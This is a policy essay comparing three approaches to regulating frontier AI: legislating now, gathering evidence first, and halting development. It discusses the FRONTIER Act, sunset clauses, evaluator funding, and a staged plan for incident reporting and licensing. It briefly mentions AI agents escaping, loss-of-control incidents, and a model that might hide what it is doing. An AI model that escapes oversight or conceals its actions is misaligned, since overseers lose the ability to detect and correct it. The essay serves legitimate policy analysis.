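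A law can also tie duties to measured capability. Skladany proposes triggers and sliding scales, so that a legislature could pass a full set of rules now and have most of them apply only if models reached certain levels. He argues that this would make the law more predictable, because developers would know beforehand which duties each advance would bring. That is true if everyone can agree on the measurement, but METR's time horizon, for example, depends heavily on how testers score cheating. The FRONTIER Act's heavier duties instead depend on a developer's spending on AI over the previous 36 months, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A company can read that figure from its own accounts, though spending is a weak indicator of what a model can do.

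*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies write a scale of hazard levels for AI, with required safeguards at each level. The Energy Department already sorts nuclear facilities this way, and biology laboratories have biosafety levels. The agencies would have six months to cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Six months is enough time to write a rough first version, but probably not one that two inspectors would apply the same way.

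Emergency powers need less preparation, because an official has to judge only one model in one situation. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary could renew it only on a fresh finding. The expiry dates limit how long an official could misuse the power, but a hospital or bank that relied on the model would still lose it without warning.

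The bill would give the Secretary rather little information on which to base a finding. Only the verifiers of the roughly five largest developers would have to warn the government of an imminent danger. Developers would have to report incidents, but officials would have no power to demand documents about those incidents.

Sunset clauses end a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, which makes mistakes easier to remove. The draft Great American AI Act had one for CAISI, whose authorities would have ended three years after enactment, according to Roll Call. A good engineer might hesitate to join an agency with a closing date, and a developer might decide to wait for it to close. It seems better to let individual rules expire and keep the agency that learns from them. A review clause, such as California's yearly review of its definitions, is milder, but the legislature can ignore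 the review.

Congress can also fund inspectors before there are rules for them to enforce. The same draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and let it pay experts more, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). At $250,000 a person, that would cover 400 people, perhaps as many as now work on independent safety assessment of frontier AI worldwide. The centre would have to train many of its own staff, so the money has to come early. Some staff might spend a year without clear duties, which legislators would have to defend to voters. The sponsors dropped the funding but kept the duties when they turned this part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act.

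### The case for legislating now

The plan's supporters say that legal duties create institutions and evidence, so it makes no sense to wait for either before legislating. Nobody builds an auditing firm to sell audits that companies can refuse. Illinois will require developers to have auditors from 2028, which gives accountants and engineers a reason to learn the work now. Similarly, nobody can count how often AI agents escape unless developers have to report it, so if a government waits for evidence before it legislates, companies decide how much evidence it gets.

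ARI and its allies told the Senate in September that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They also argued that that summer's incidents had already given Congress enough reason to act.

An early law will contain mistakes, but once an agency exists, it can correct them. There may also be few good opportunities to pass one. Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice in November, and that interest could fade.

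Supporters disagree about how weak a first law to accept. Hashim fears that a bill like Anthropic's could "slam" the window shut, because Congress would think it had dealt with the problem. The steamboat laws are some evidence for this, since 14 years passed between the weak Act and the better one.

### The case for evidence first

*Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) is a draft federal statute based on a version of this plan. It would require frontier developers to be open about what they do, reinforce ordinary liability law, and set a three-year "national learning period" to prevent a patchwork of precautionary rules. People who favour this approach want some law now, but they object to fixing technical requirements that nobody yet knows how to write.

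The best argument for waiting to legislate is that a wrong rule does harm for a long time. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, written for heavy steam engines on the roads, required someone to walk ahead of each vehicle. It still applied when the first motor cars arrived, and Parliament did not exempt them until 1896. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The Center for a New American Security projected that a training run of that size would cost only $31 million by 2029. On that projection, the law would have stopped covering such models just as more companies became able to build them.

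Once large developers have built their compliance departments around a legally required audit, they have a reason to defend it, and new competitors have to pay for the same audit even if it tests the wrong things. Only a few hundred people can evaluate frontier models. If a law has them checking paperwork, they will have less time to develop the tests that are widely agreed to be missing.

The weak point is the assumption that evidence will keep coming without a law requiring it. CAISI has stopped publishing its evaluations, and developers can end an outside evaluator's access whenever they like. Ball's transparency duties would help keep evidence coming, which makes his plan closer to the first plan than the labels suggest.

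### The case for a halt

Steamboats and aircraft became safe because engineers and officials survived each disaster and improved the rules. Supporters of a halt say that nobody can count on this with AI more powerful than people, because if such a system escaped and could not be stopped, there would be no chance to pass a better law. They conclude that a government should not let anyone build the next model until it can tell a safe model from a dangerous one. Representative Greg Casar, quoted by Common Dreams, said, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control".

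Suppose a one-year halt loses the world benefits worth *B* and reduces the chance of an irrecoverable disaster by *r*. If the loss from the disaster would be *L*, the halt is worth it when *r* × *L* is greater than *B*. If *L* is 1,000 times *B*, a reduction of just over a tenth of a percentage point is enough. Someone who counts all future generations in *L* will accept a halt for a much smaller reduction.

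But *r* includes only the risk that the halt removes, not the risk it postpones. If developers and governments spent the year arguing and then resumed with the same tests and inspectors, the danger would be just as large a year later. The halt has to produce groundwork and hold in other countries. Supporters answer that companies with billions of dollars of idle chips would have a strong incentive to pay for the research.

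Some delay is possible without a law. Dario Amodei, who opposes a pause, said on 30 November that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. At a four-month doubling time, six weeks is about a third of a doubling.

### Where the three plans disagree

People in all three groups want better tests, more evaluators and honest incident reports. They differ on several questions of fact.

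The timing of legislation depends partly on how soon a model could cause an irreversible disaster. If that is ten years away, three years are well worth spending on learning, but if it is one year away, a law that takes effect in 18 months is too late, and only emergency powers or a halt would help.

They also disagree about whether smaller failures will come first. The break-in at Hugging Face was a warning of this kind, because people noticed it, contained it and changed their practices. Someone who expects more such warnings can plan to learn from them. A supporter of a halt would reply that a more capable model might give no warning, since it would be able to hide what it was doing.

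The choice between the first two plans depends heavily on how easily a legislature can correct a bad law. The EU changed its high-risk duties within two years, which is encouraging, but only by delaying them. Legislators may find it easier to loosen a rule that companies dislike than to tighten one that companies have got used to. Congress did tighten the steamboat laws, but each time after many deaths.

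The last disagreement is about whether companies will produce the evidence unless the law requires it, and the White House accord is a partial test. If the auditors its signatories hire get real access and publish criticism, the case for waiting to legislate will be stronger. If they publish nothing of substance by mid-2027, it will be hard to argue that voluntary arrangements can supply the evidence for a later law.

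### What depends on what

Some of the groundwork is circular. A good standard depends on good tests, and evaluators can't develop good tests without access to the most capable models and to records of what has gone wrong. Developers may refuse that access until a law compels them, and legislators hesitate to pass the law without a standard. Legislators can break this circle by requiring access and incident reporting first, because neither depends on knowing what a safe model looks like.

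| Groundwork | What it needs first | What can start without a new law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common categories for incidents | An agreed list of harms | Developers and evaluators can agree on them now |
| Compulsory incident reports | Common categories, and staff who can read the reports | Voluntary reporting |
| Trained evaluators | Money, and access to models | Some hiring and training within present budgets |
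| Tests and hazard levels | Evaluators, access and incident records | Research, trial runs and publication of results |
| Independent audits | Something to audit against, and officials who can recognise a bad auditor | Audits under the accord; standard contracts |
| Emergency stop power | Early warnings, working shutdown controls and a quick appeal | Shutdown drills |
| Prior approval | Reliable tests and enough staff to meet deadlines | Practice reviews with no legal effect |
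| Treaty verification | Reporting at home, and tested ways to monitor chips | Pilot projects; sharing methods with other governments |

The table puts government evaluators ahead of private auditors, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* gives a good reason for that order. No private market for checking frontier developers exists yet, so the government has to do the checking at first. It could gradually hand the work over to approved firms as they appear, while keeping the power to step in.

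California's November plan gets the order roughly right by starting with reporting. Developers would have to report any loss of control, whether or not it hurt anyone, and the deadline for most reports would fall from 15 days to two. Every quarter they would also tell the state what share of their computing power goes to AI systems doing AI research. The state could later use those figures to set a cap on that share. Officials still have to define AI research well enough that a company can't avoid the rule by calling the work something else. Wiblin notes that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, did not mention the cap when he welcomed the plan.

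A federal statute could follow the same order. Incident reporting, whistleblower protection, access for evaluators, an emergency power and funding for hiring could take effect within weeks of enactment. Audits against an initial set of hazard levels could start about a year later, and the agency would revise those levels every few months.

Prior approval is harder to schedule, because nobody knows when the tests will be good enough. The European Commission faced the same difficulty in 2025 and proposed that the postponed high-risk duties begin once the standards were ready, or by a final date if they were not. The legislators preferred fixed dates, which companies can plan around.

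For frontier models, waiting until evaluations are reliable before requiring licenses may be worth the loss of a predictable start date. Congress could, for example, start licensing once two teams of evaluators had separately rated the same ten models and agreed on at least nine. Developers might then try to keep the evaluations unreliable, so the statute would also need a final date for licensing to begin. If the evaluators still disagreed on that date, licensing could at first cover only the open publication of the most capable models' files. Publication is irreversible, and an official can tell that a company is about to publish a model without testing it.
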